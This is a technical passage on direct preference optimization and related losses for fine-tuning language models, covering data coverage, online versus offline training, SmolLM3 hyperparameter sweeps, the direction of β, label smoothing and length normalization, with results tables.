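Stopping a long run partway also differs from completing a shorter one, because the learning rate usually declines towards the end of a run. If a score peaks after 80,000 of 260,000 pairs, the developer should try a complete run on 80,000 pairs before settling on that checkpoint.

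## Inputs and answers the preference data did not cover

A preference dataset usually compares only two of the many answers a model could give to a prompt, and it leaves out most of the prompts that users will send. An answer missing from the data can gain probability without changing the training loss. On an unfamiliar prompt, the model relies on what it learned from other prompts, which may not apply. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarization runs, the test posts came from the same dataset as the training posts, so missing answers are the more likely cause of the decline.

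### An answer that nobody compared

Suppose, as in Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' example, that a prompt has three possible answers and judges compared only two of them. The reference model gives each of the three a probability of one third. The table shows two policies that have the same DPO loss at β = 0.1.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Third answer | DPO loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
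| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.608 | 0.20 |
| Policy B | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.608 | 0.82 |

Both policies make the chosen answer six times as likely as the rejected one, but policy B almost always gives the third answer, which could be excellent or useless. In RLHF, the KL penalty on policy B would be four times as large. The policy would also keep sampling the third answer during training, and the reward model would score it, though not necessarily correctly.

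If the data included another comparison, implying that the chosen answer should be twice as likely as the third, only policy A would fit. In general, the data determine the whole policy if chains of comparisons link all the answers and each comparison has enough labels. The data then fix the ratio between any two probabilities, and the probabilities must sum to one. If an answer is never compared with any other, its probability can take any value.

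Coverage is the extent to which the data include the answers that a policy might give. In DPO's derivation, the policy with the lowest loss is also the best one under the KL penalty, but this holds only if the comparisons include every answer that the reference model could write. Real data include far fewer. If a prompt appears once with two answers, an answer that the source writes 1% of the time has only a 2% chance of being one of them. The probabilities that the trained policy assigns to missing answers depend on how the network generalizes.

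### Tests on safety and code

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compare DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method often used in RLHF. They prove that any policy PPO can find by maximizing a learned reward also minimizes the DPO loss. The reverse isn't true. In their counterexample, the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and never gives a third. If the data prefer the first answer to the second, the DPO loss is

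$$\log\left(1+\Big(\frac{b}{a}\Big)^{\beta}\right),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the policy's probabilities for the first and second answers. The loss reaches its minimum when $b=0$, even if $a$ is only 0.1 and the third answer gets the other 0.9. PPO can't reach that policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for an answer that the reference model never gives. Real language models give every answer at least a tiny probability, so in practice the penalty discourages such answers without ruling them out.

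Xu and colleagues also trained a small network with eight prompts and eight possible answers. DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23, even though that answer was missing from the data. The learned reward model also overrated some missing answers, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

They then trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. The model's SFT data came from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, so its answers differed from those in the preference data. The table includes several attempts to reduce this mismatch or clean up the preference pairs.

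| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | -2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | -4.19 |
| DPO after more SFT, on SafeRLHF's safe answers | 71.8% | -1.62 |
| Same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | -2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on newly sampled answers | 99.9% | -2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

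The extra SFT brought the reference model closer to the preference data and raised the share of safe answers by 16 percentage points. Some of this gain may have come directly from imitating safe answers. In iterative DPO, each new round trained on answers that the current model had written and a reward model had labelled. The resulting model was as safe as the one trained with PPO but much less helpful.

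DPO did far worse on programming problems. The table gives the percentage of problems that CodeLlama-34B solved. The model had five attempts per problem on APPS, and ten submissions selected from 1,000 programs on CodeContest.

| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| DPO on the dataset's programs | – | – | 0 |
| Repeated DPO | 34.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
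| PPO | 44.4 | 9.1 | 22.4 |

After one epoch of DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, the model wrote many meaningless fragments of code. Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's weakness to answers outside the data, but their comparison with PPO doesn't isolate that cause. PPO's reward came from test cases, which gave it nearly perfect feedback on every program it wrote. Repeated DPO used the same tests to label its pairs, but when the model had found no correct program for an APPS problem, the chosen answer came from the dataset. PPO also needed careful tuning, and its basic form solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half as many as the SFT model. DPO's score of zero may therefore reflect its settings as well as its loss.

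### Where the probability goes

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes how such failures could arise. Rejected answers quickly lose probability, and training then mostly suppresses them instead of improving the chosen ones. Eventually the chosen answers become less likely too, and the lost probability spreads to answers outside the data.

DPO can make answers that are missing from the preference data more likely, as an experiment with a small network showed. The network had four prompts and ten possible answers, of which four appeared as chosen, four appeared as rejected, and two never appeared. During 500 epochs of DPO, the chosen answers first became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended. Later, the chosen answers became less likely and the two missing answers more likely. The effect was mild when chosen and rejected answers both started at a probability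 of 0.12, which represented on-policy data, and worse when one or both started at 0.02.

Yan and colleagues argue that this happens because the derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected answer's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, while the derivative for the chosen answer vanishes. Like Liu and colleagues' account of answer length, this argument does not account for the fact that training changes the probabilities only indirectly, through the model's parameters. In their appendix, Yan and colleagues find that the gradients for individual tokens are of similar size in both answers. They also acknowledge that the long training in the toy experiment exaggerates the effect.

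The experiments with real models used about 5,800 mathematics problems and two Baichuan2 models. The chosen answers came from either the 33-billion-parameter model or the dataset's solutions, and the rejected answers came from either the same model or a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows the percentage of test solutions that GPT-4 rated fully correct and the average change in log-probability per token for the 33B model.

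| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Correct, 13B | Correct, 33B | Change in chosen (nats) | Change in rejected (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | Before DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 | – | – |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 37.1 | 47.5 | -0.003 | -0.004 |
| Dataset | Baichuan2-33B | 32.9 | 44.2 | +0.158 | -0.073 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | 28.3 | 44.5 | +0.002 | -0.313 |
| Dataset | Qwen | 26.8 | 46.6 | +0.057 | -0.078 |

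Pairs written by Baichuan2-33B gave the best results for both models. But the chosen answers lost probability with those pairs and gained it with all the others, the opposite of what the toy experiment would suggest. The 13B model shows the same pattern. As Yan and colleagues emphasize, rejected answers lost the least probability in the best runs, but among the other runs a smaller loss did not mean a better model. The toy experiment shows that DPO can move probability to answers missing from the preference data, but the log-probabilities provide no evidence that this is why the real models did worse.

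The results also favour on-policy data less clearly than they appear to. For the 33B model, training on pairs written entirely by other sources worked nearly as well, and the difference of less than one point could be chance. The 13B model's "on-policy" answers came from the 33B model and were much less likely under the 13B model, with a typical token probability of 40%, compared with 70% under the 33B model.

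### Ranking unfamiliar answers

Researchers often use the implicit reward to study how a policy handles unfamiliar prompts. A policy trained with DPO can judge two answers by picking the one with the higher implicit reward. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared this method with separate reward models trained on the same data. They trained three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on one preference dataset and tested them on pairs from five others.

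On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the separate reward model and the implicit reward were about equally accurate, with the separate model ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the separate model was ahead in over 90%. Lin and colleagues reported that the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most under these distribution shifts.

They also tested changes in prompts and answers separately. To test new prompts, they trained a 2-billion-parameter model on comparisons of Reddit summaries and evaluated it on summaries of news articles. To test new answers, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but replaced its answers with text from two versions of Llama 3. The implicit reward was less accurate than the separate reward model in both tests.

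A policy can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. Pythia-1B's implicit reward picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, even though Pythia-1B couldn't write a single valid route. This is evidence against the explanation that language models are poor implicit reward models because they have to learn to write good answers, which is harder than recognizing them.

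Training can produce a margin of δ without making correct answers more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely as before. For a margin of 1 at β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. Even with an increase that large, an answer that started at one in a trillion would appear only once in about 45 million attempts.

Razin and colleagues instead blame the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording. A separate reward model computes its score from the hidden embedding of the whole answer. If training changes only the final layer that produces this score, one step on a preference pair changes the reward of another answer $\bar y$ in proportion to

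$$\langle h_{\bar y},\;h_{y_w}-h_{y_l}\rangle,$$

where $h$ is the hidden embedding of the prompt and answer together. A paraphrase of the chosen answer usually has a similar embedding, so its reward rises as well.

The implicit reward can fail to rank answers that did not appear in the preference data. When answers are one token long and the hidden embeddings are fixed, the loss depends only on the unembeddings of the two compared tokens, so training changes no others. After learning to prefer "Yes" to "No", the model still has the same logits for "Sure" and "Never", so its implicit reward can't be used to rank those two. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting, accuracy on such unseen answers stays at 50% however long training continues.

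They then trained all the parameters of four small models. The preferred answers expressed agreement with a statement, and the rejected ones expressed disagreement. Both kinds of reward ranked all the original answers correctly. On paraphrases, the separate reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards did so only 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, so training had reversed the preference for new wording, much as training on "No" and "Never" could make "Yes" more likely.

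The effect was smaller with realistic chat data. The table gives average accuracy for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. RewardMATH is a dataset of correct and incorrect math solutions.

| Training data | Test pairs | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
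| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The third row shows that DPO does not always generalize worse. After training on chat, the implicit reward was ten points more accurate on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. Lin and colleagues mainly tested chat, question answering and summaries, so the changes they studied may have been closer to changes of wording than of subject.

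These accuracies measure how well a policy ranks answers from other sources, which can be very different from how well it writes its own, as the route-finding experiment shows.

### Skills the preference data left out

Training on a narrow set of prompts can also affect what a model writes on other subjects. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained SFT versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with DPO on several public datasets, including Code-Preference-Pairs, which contained only programming tasks. The table shows some of the models' scores before and after training on that dataset.

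| Benchmark | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 57.9 | 70.7 | 72.7 | 84.5 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 12.1 | 15.1 | 36.2 | 36.3 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 72.5 | 69.9 | 68.1 | 71.1 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 60.4 | 53.4 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| ARC-C (reasoning) | 55.0 | 45.1 | 59.2 | 59.6 |

Both models became much better at code. Llama's scores fell on eight of the twelve other benchmarks, in some cases by 6 to 10 points, while Qwen's fell on four, by less than 3 points each. The two models trained on the same pairs, so the subjects missing from the data don't alone determine how much a model's other scores fall.

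Preference data can also easily leave out long documents. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) introduces a 3-billion-parameter model built for long texts, reasoning and several languages. After SFT, its developers used anchored preference optimization on preference pairs that the model had not written itself. According to the machine-learning company Weights & Biases, they then merged the resulting weights with those of an earlier checkpoint to preserve the model's ability to reason over long texts.

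Merging combines the parameters of two networks without further training. In its simplest form, it takes a weighted average:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=(1-w)\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}+w\,\theta_{\text{earlier}}.$$

If a parameter is 0.50 in the tuned model and 0.40 in the earlier one, averaging them with a weight of $w=0.1$ on the earlier model gives 0.49. Averaging can work when both models come from the same training run, because their parameters are still similar enough to combine. A small weight on the earlier model may recover a lost skill while keeping most of what the later training added.

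The merge can repair damage from any stage after the earlier checkpoint, including SFT, so its success isn't evidence that the preference pairs caused the problem. A developer could find which stage caused it by running the same long-document test before and after each one.

### Sampling new answers during training

Online training addresses missing answers by having the current policy write new ones, which a reward model or another judge then compares. In the three-answer example, policy B gives the third answer 93% of the time, so 13% of its sampled pairs would compare that answer with one of the others. Fifty pairs would include six or seven such comparisons, and a reliable judge would quickly reveal whether the third answer was bad, whereas a fixed dataset might never include that answer.

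Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured the benefit of online over offline training on four datasets in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They first trained an 11-billion-parameter model to stand in for human judges and relabelled all the data with it. The offline policies, with 770 million parameters, learned directly from these labels. The online policies generated their own answers and learned from comparisons made by a preference model trained on the same labels. Both groups used the IPO loss, so the main difference was where the answers came from.

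At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally produced better answers than the offline ones, and their best results were better on all four datasets. The result is more convincing because Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training. The advantage was large for summaries and helpful dialogue and smaller on the other two datasets.

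To test whether coverage explained the gap between online and offline training, researchers saved every answer pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. Using exactly the same answers brought little improvement except on Chatbot Arena data. Shuffling did harm only when it was heavy. This suggests that a model benefits from seeing comparisons of answers it is likely to write at that point in training.

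Coverage mattered more in other settings. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with SFT on the better answer in each pair, training on shuffled data worked about as well as online training. With larger policies (up to 11 billion parameters), training on shuffled data came closer to online results on two of three tasks. The gap between online training and training on the original data narrowed more slowly as policies grew.

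Better answers in the dataset helped little by themselves. Offline training on pairs written by the final online policy improved only slightly on the SFT model, although the online policy itself was much better. According to the theory, offline training should have produced a better policy than the one that wrote the data. Tang and colleagues suspect that the theory fails here because it assumes full coverage. Pairs worked better when at least one answer came from the SFT model, which is the starting point for training.

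The offline policies wrote worse answers than the online policies, but they ranked more of the dataset's pairs correctly, at 60 to 70% compared with less than 50%.

Online training still depends on its judge. Lin and colleagues gave Gemma-2B two further rounds of DPO on its own new answers. With a separate reward model as the judge, Gemma's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9%. With the implicit reward as the judge, it rose only to 11.1%. On-policy pairs can also be uninformative, for example when a safe model refuses in nearly all of its sampled answers.

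Fixed pairs from other models can still work well. All five datasets that Djuhera and colleagues tested raised the average scores of both Llama and Qwen. UltraFeedback, whose answers came from other models, raised Llama's average from 50.1 to 51.4 and Qwen's from 56.6 to 58.4. The broader TuluDPO mixture raised the averages to 54.0 and 59.6. The experiments did not include a comparison with online training, so they don't measure how much new samples would have added.

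Olmo 3's strong-against-weak pairs are another success for offline data. They seem to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that more contrast within a pair didn't help, but that study used much smaller models and a different loss. It also created contrast by pairing early and late versions of one online policy, while Olmo 3's pairs came from two separate models of very different size. After the offline pairs, Olmo 3 was then trained with reinforcement learning on new answers of its own.

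## The SmolLM3 sweeps: whether learning rate, β and other settings help

When preference training makes a model worse, the easiest response is to keep the data and change the settings. Hugging Face tested the main settings on SmolLM3 and published the results in a training playbook in October 2025. SmolLM3 can write a long chain of reasoning before its answer, a mode called extended thinking, or answer more directly. The results are benchmark scores in each mode, so they can show that a setting does damage but not what kind.

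### Three sweeps in two reasoning modes

Hugging Face first compared several losses. For answers without extended thinking, it used existing pairs that teach a model to follow precise instructions. For extended thinking, it generated new pairs from the same prompts, with Qwen3-32B's answer as chosen and Qwen3-0.6B's as rejected. After one epoch, APO-zero scored 15 to 20 points higher than the SFT model on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. It also had the best overall results on tests unlike the training data, such as competition mathematics, so Hugging Face used it for the later sweeps.

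| Setting | Values tried | With extended thinking | Without extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | better than SFT at about 2 × 10⁻⁶, worse at higher rates | fairly stable, best at 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| β | 0.01 to 0.99 | best at 0.1 | best at 0.1, with little variation |
| Number of pairs | 2,000 to 340,000 | some drops above 100,000 | stable |

SFT used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, so the sweep supports a common rule of thumb that preference training needs about a tenth of the SFT rate. Hugging Face chose 10⁻⁶ for SmolLM3. The best learning rate was higher without extended thinking, mostly because of a single programming benchmark. Values of β below 0.1 left the model worse than it was after SFT, presumably in extended thinking, since scores without extended thinking hardly changed.

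Extended thinking was the more fragile mode in every sweep, possibly because small errors have more chances to accumulate in long answers. On the AIME25 math problems, SmolLM3's median solution had about 16,000 tokens with extended thinking and 2,000 without. If training gave each token a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the solution, a 2,000-token solution would fail 18% of the time and a 16,000-token solution 80% of the time. Real models can notice and correct some mistakes, so the difference would be smaller in practice.

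### Which way β works

DPO's derivation implies that a high β keeps the model close to the reference model and a low β lets it match the preference data more closely. Hugging Face's own documentation for the trainer agrees, but the playbook states the opposite. EasyDeL's *dpo config*, the documentation of another training library, also associates higher values with more focus on matching preferences.

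SmolLM3's loss was APO-zero, so the derivation of DPO doesn't settle the question. The gradient that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give for APO-zero does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\Big[\delta\big(\hat r(y_w)\big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\delta\big(\hat r(y_l)\big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big],\qquad \delta(z)=\sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big).$$

The weight δ is 0.25 at the start, when both implicit rewards are zero, and falls below 3% of that value once a reward reaches 5 or -5. Since β scales the reward, an answer's log-probability has to change by 500 nats for its reward to reach 5 or -5 at β = 0.01, by 50 nats at β = 0.1 and by 5 nats at β = 0.99. With APO-zero, as with DPO, the log-probabilities stop moving sooner when β is larger.

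The β in front of the bracket makes the first gradients smaller when β is low. With plain gradient descent, a short run at a low β could therefore stay closer to the reference model, as the playbook says. But developers usually train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which Hugging Face calls the default for this stage. These optimizers divide each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a constant factor such as β largely cancels out. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) also describe KL divergence as near zero at the high end of the β range for losses with a reference model, including APO-zero.

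Correcting the direction of β reverses the lesson of the sweep. Hugging Face concluded that matching the preference data helped SmolLM3 more than staying close to the reference model, and warned that a high β might erase abilities acquired during SFT. With the direction corrected, SmolLM3 did worse when a lower β allowed it to move further from the reference model, so the warning applies to low values. The scores support this reading, because a model held close to its SFT checkpoint should score about the same as that checkpoint, and SmolLM3 scored worse at low β. Measuring each run's KL divergence from the reference model would show which reading is correct.

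If a model is losing skills, a developer who follows the playbook's mistaken explanation would lower β, which would probably make the problem worse.

### Converting β between losses

Length-normalized DPO multiplies β by the average change per token instead of the total. On an answer of $|y|$ tokens, it therefore acts like ordinary DPO with

$$\beta_{\text{sum}}=\frac{\beta_{\text{norm}}}{|y|}.$$

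The Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 developers' length-normalized β of 5 is a looser constraint than DPO's usual β of 0.1 on an answer of 182 tokens, the average in the UltraFeedback experiments with Llama-2. Dividing by the answer's length gives the equivalent ordinary β, which here is 5/182, or about 0.027, roughly a quarter of the usual value. The equivalent falls from 0.05 for an answer of 100 tokens to 0.005 for one of 1,000. Matching ordinary DPO at β = 0.1 on 182-token answers would require a normalized β of about 18.

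Other losses need other conversions, so the table compares them by the gap in log-probability at which training on a pair nearly stops. For DPO, length-normalized DPO and SimPO, the table puts this point at a scaled margin of 5, as in the earlier calculation of demand. For IPO, it is the target itself. The last three rows use the best settings that Gorbatovski and colleagues found for chat training of Llama-3.1-8B.

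| Loss | β | Gap for 182-token answers (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, usual value | 0.1 | 50 |
| Length-normalized DPO, Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 | 5 | 182 |
| DPO, best for Llama-3.1-8B | 0.003 | 1,670 |
| IPO, best for Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 500 |
| SimPO, best for Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 1,000 |

The best values of β in the last three rows differ by a factor of 1,000, but the gaps differ by a factor of just over three. These gaps are limits that one epoch of training may not reach.

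The best β depends on the task, even for the same loss. For DPO, it ranged from 0.003 for chat with Llama-3.1-8B to 0.1 for mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B. For APO-zero, it ranged from 0.0005 to 0.01, far below the 0.1 that suited SmolLM3.

Gorbatovski and colleagues found that quality depended on the ratio of the learning rate to β in much the same way for their 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter chat models. This makes sense because a higher learning rate moves the model faster and a lower β lets it move further. The finding also suggests another reason why SmolLM3's best β was 0.1. If Hugging Face had already tuned the learning rate at TRL's default β of 0.1, a later sweep of β would tend to peak near that value. The best ratio doesn't carry over to new tasks, though. For DPO, the best ratio for chat with Llama-3.1-8B was about 67 times the best ratio for mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B.

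*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes tuning γ, the target margin in SimPO, which it argues matters more than β. It treats DPO as already having a different γ for each pair of answers, equal to β times the reference model's preference between them. But a good γ is no easier to carry over between models than a good β. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' mathematics runs with SimPO, the best ratio of γ to β was 0.8 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.05 for the 14-billion-parameter one.

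### Eight losses with tuned settings

Hugging Face's preference for APO-zero conflicts with the broadest comparison of losses. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained eight losses on the same data and tuned β and the learning rate for nearly all of them, using about 651 GPU-days in total. Four of the losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores, while the other four (APO-zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) push each score separately. ORPO and ASFT need no reference model, because they score an answer by its odds, $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is its length-normalized probability.

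The chat columns give length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last column gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Loss | Chat, Llama-3.2-3B | Chat, Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.0 | 10.3 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 11.4 | 26.8 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 11.2 | 28.2 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 10.6 | 27.7 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 10.7 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| APO-zero | 10.4 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
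| NCA | 10.3 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 10.6 | 23.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | 10.6 | 20.8 | 30.8 |

On the 3-billion-parameter chat model, which is the same size as SmolLM3, the choice of loss made little difference. On the two larger models, every loss based on a difference beat every loss that scores answers separately. Lucky settings probably don't explain the result on the 8-billion-parameter model, because the same split appeared when the researchers averaged each loss's three best runs.

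Their explanation is that when a loss scores answers separately, it usually changes if both scores for a prompt rise or fall together, so the model uses some of its capacity to adjust the overall level for each prompt instead of ranking difficult pairs. A loss based on the difference between the scores ignores these shared changes, which also makes likelihood displacement possible. In a test with tiny networks, the gap between the two kinds of loss appeared only when some prompts had higher scores overall than others, and it vanished once the network was large enough to do both. If this is right, controlling the absolute probability of answers can make a model worse at ranking them.

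The data may also explain why APO-zero did well on SmolLM3. The chosen answers in the extended thinking pairs came from a much stronger model, and APO-zero suits such pairs. But a stronger source isn't always enough. When D'Oosterlinck and colleagues paired GPT-4 Turbo's unrevised answers with Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own, even the best checkpoints lost 1.7 points on MixEval-Hard with APO-zero and 5.0 with DPO, while plain SFT on the chosen answers gained 2.5.

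### Lower learning rates, larger β and fewer epochs

All three remedies limit how far training moves the model, so they target overoptimization and the loss of existing skills. The Allen Institute for AI tested them in 2024 while developing Tulu 3. It trained an early SFT checkpoint on UltraFeedback and averaged the scores across a set of benchmarks.

| Loss | Learning rate | β | Epochs | Average score |
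|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |
| DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 3 | 55.2 |
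| SimPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 1 | 51.8 |
| SimPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 1 | 52.9 |

With three epochs of length-normalized DPO, the model lost nearly nine points at β = 2 and finished at its starting score at β = 15. At β = 5, cutting the learning rate to a fifth added 2.7 points, and training for one epoch instead of three added 3.9. Reducing the epochs was therefore the best of the three remedies here, and the only one that saves computation. Each row is a single run, so differences of a point or less mean little.

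The best learning rate also depends on the data. For the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, reducing the rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ raised the average score from 71.1 to 74.4 on one mixture of preference data. On another mixture, the same change lowered the average from 72.7 to 71.2, so a rate that is too low can keep the model from learning enough from useful pairs.

Batch size, the number of pairs in each update, further complicates the choice because smaller batches mean more updates per epoch. Alrashed (2024), in *SmolTulu*, trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models with length-normalized DPO. The model with the higher ratio of learning rate to batch size scored higher on IFEval (67.7% vs. 56.6%) but lower on ARC, a set of science questions (51.5% vs. 57.1%). These differences are weak evidence about preference training, because the two models started from different SFT checkpoints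 that already scored 61.0% and 47.8% on IFEval, respectively. During DPO, the model with the lower ratio gained more on both benchmarks.

All three remedies delay damage more than they prevent it, because none of them changes which answers gain probability. With a high β, DPO's optimal margin is still infinite when a pair's labels all agree, and even one epoch was too long for many of the Pythia summarization models. Training less helps least when the updates go in the wrong direction from the start, as in the safety runs where Gemma and Llama lost refusals within about a dozen updates.

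### Adding an NLL term

An NLL term targets likelihood displacement directly. It kept refusal rates from falling in Razin and colleagues' safety runs but did not remove the dominant token in the Llama-2 experiments.

ORPO and ASFT normally include an SFT loss on the chosen answers. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B using each method with and without this term, after a separate SFT stage. Removing the term raised ORPO's length-corrected win rate from 13.4% to 24.1% and ASFT's from 11.4% to 16.4%. The model had already been fine-tuned on the same chosen answers, so the term mostly repeated earlier training. Its weight relative to the preference loss was also at least one, compared with 0.2 in Llama 3, and a smaller weight might have done less harm.

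The term opposes the fall in probability but doesn't remove its cause, because the gradients of the two answers overlap as much as before. It helps most when the chosen answers are worth imitating closely, such as correct solutions to math problems, and least when the model already writes better answers.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing treats each preference label as possibly wrong. Suppose the chance of a wrong label is ε and the margin is $m$. The usual smoothed loss is

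$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m),$$

and it is lowest at $m=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. With ε = 0.1, the best margin is 2.2, or a gap of 22 nats at β = 0.1. Smoothing thus removes one cause of overoptimization, DPO's infinite best margin. It also gives β control over the end point, because doubling β halves the best gap.

Label smoothing can't prevent likelihood displacement, since the smoothed loss still depends only on the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards. It also weakens the training signal from correct labels as much as from wrong ones.

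TRL uses the same setting for a different purpose in its "robust" loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The plus sign makes the average loss over randomly flipped labels equal to the loss on correct ones, but it also makes the loss keep falling as the margin grows. At ε = 0.1, the push towards a larger margin never drops below a fifth of its initial strength, whereas in ordinary DPO it approaches zero. A developer who chose this loss to keep margins small would get larger ones instead. Another TRL loss, EXO, requires some smoothing, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* recommends a value of only 0.001.

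The case for label smoothing rests more on this mathematics than on experiments. Neither the Tulu 3 comparison nor the one by Gorbatovski and colleagues lists it among the settings varied, and *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) sets it to zero in all but one set of experiments.

Wrong labels seem to be common. Djuhera and colleagues scored the answers in several public datasets with a separate reward model. In the four datasets that weren't limited to code, the rejected answer scored higher in 20 to 30% of pairs. Some of these disagreements must be the reward model's errors. Removing such pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer3, raised average benchmark scores by 0.7 points for a Llama model and 0.4 for a Qwen model. Filtering removes only the suspect pairs, while smoothing weakens every label equally, but the measured gains from filtering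 were small.

### Length normalization

Length normalization is meant to reduce verbosity. The Tulu 3 team preferred it to plain DPO and SimPO, but their table supports that choice only weakly. They ran plain DPO only once, for three epochs at β = 0.1, and it scored 55.2. The closest normalized run used the same learning rate and number of epochs, with β = 15 (equivalent to about 0.08 in plain DPO for a 182-token answer), and scored 55.7. The clear improvement, to 57.3, came in a normalized run with a single epoch, which the team didn't try with plain DPO.

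*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) compared the same three losses over a range of settings. At their best, DPO, length-normalized DPO and SimPO differed by no more than 0.05 points on average, and direct comparisons between their answers were close to even. But across all the settings tried, the two normalized losses did better on average. Normalization therefore helps most when developers can do only a few runs. SimPO moved further from the SFT model than length-normalized DPO did.

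Length normalization may remove one cause of long answers, but it doesn't remove the length bias in the preference pairs, as Olmo 3 showed. The main drawback is having to choose β again. A value of 0.1 kept from ordinary DPO acts like 0.0005 on a 182-token answer, which risks the kind of collapse seen in Llama-2.

### Changing the pairs instead

Training on more preference pairs doesn't reliably improve results. SmolLM3 improved with small datasets as well as large ones. Tulu 3 reports that adding new prompts raised scores, but making more pairs from the same UltraFeedback prompts did not. Increasing the number of pairs from 64,000 to 383,000 left the average score about the same and slightly lowered scores on three benchmarks.

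The content of the pairs had a much larger effect. Djuhera and colleagues trained SmolLM3's SFT checkpoint on several datasets with identical settings: length-normalized DPO, β = 5, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and one epoch.

| Preference data | Average of 14 benchmarks | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 46.6 | 68.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 45.7 | 62.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 45.9 | 61.4 |
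| HelpSteer | 46.5 | 64.4 |
| ORPO dataset | 49.6 | 69.7 |
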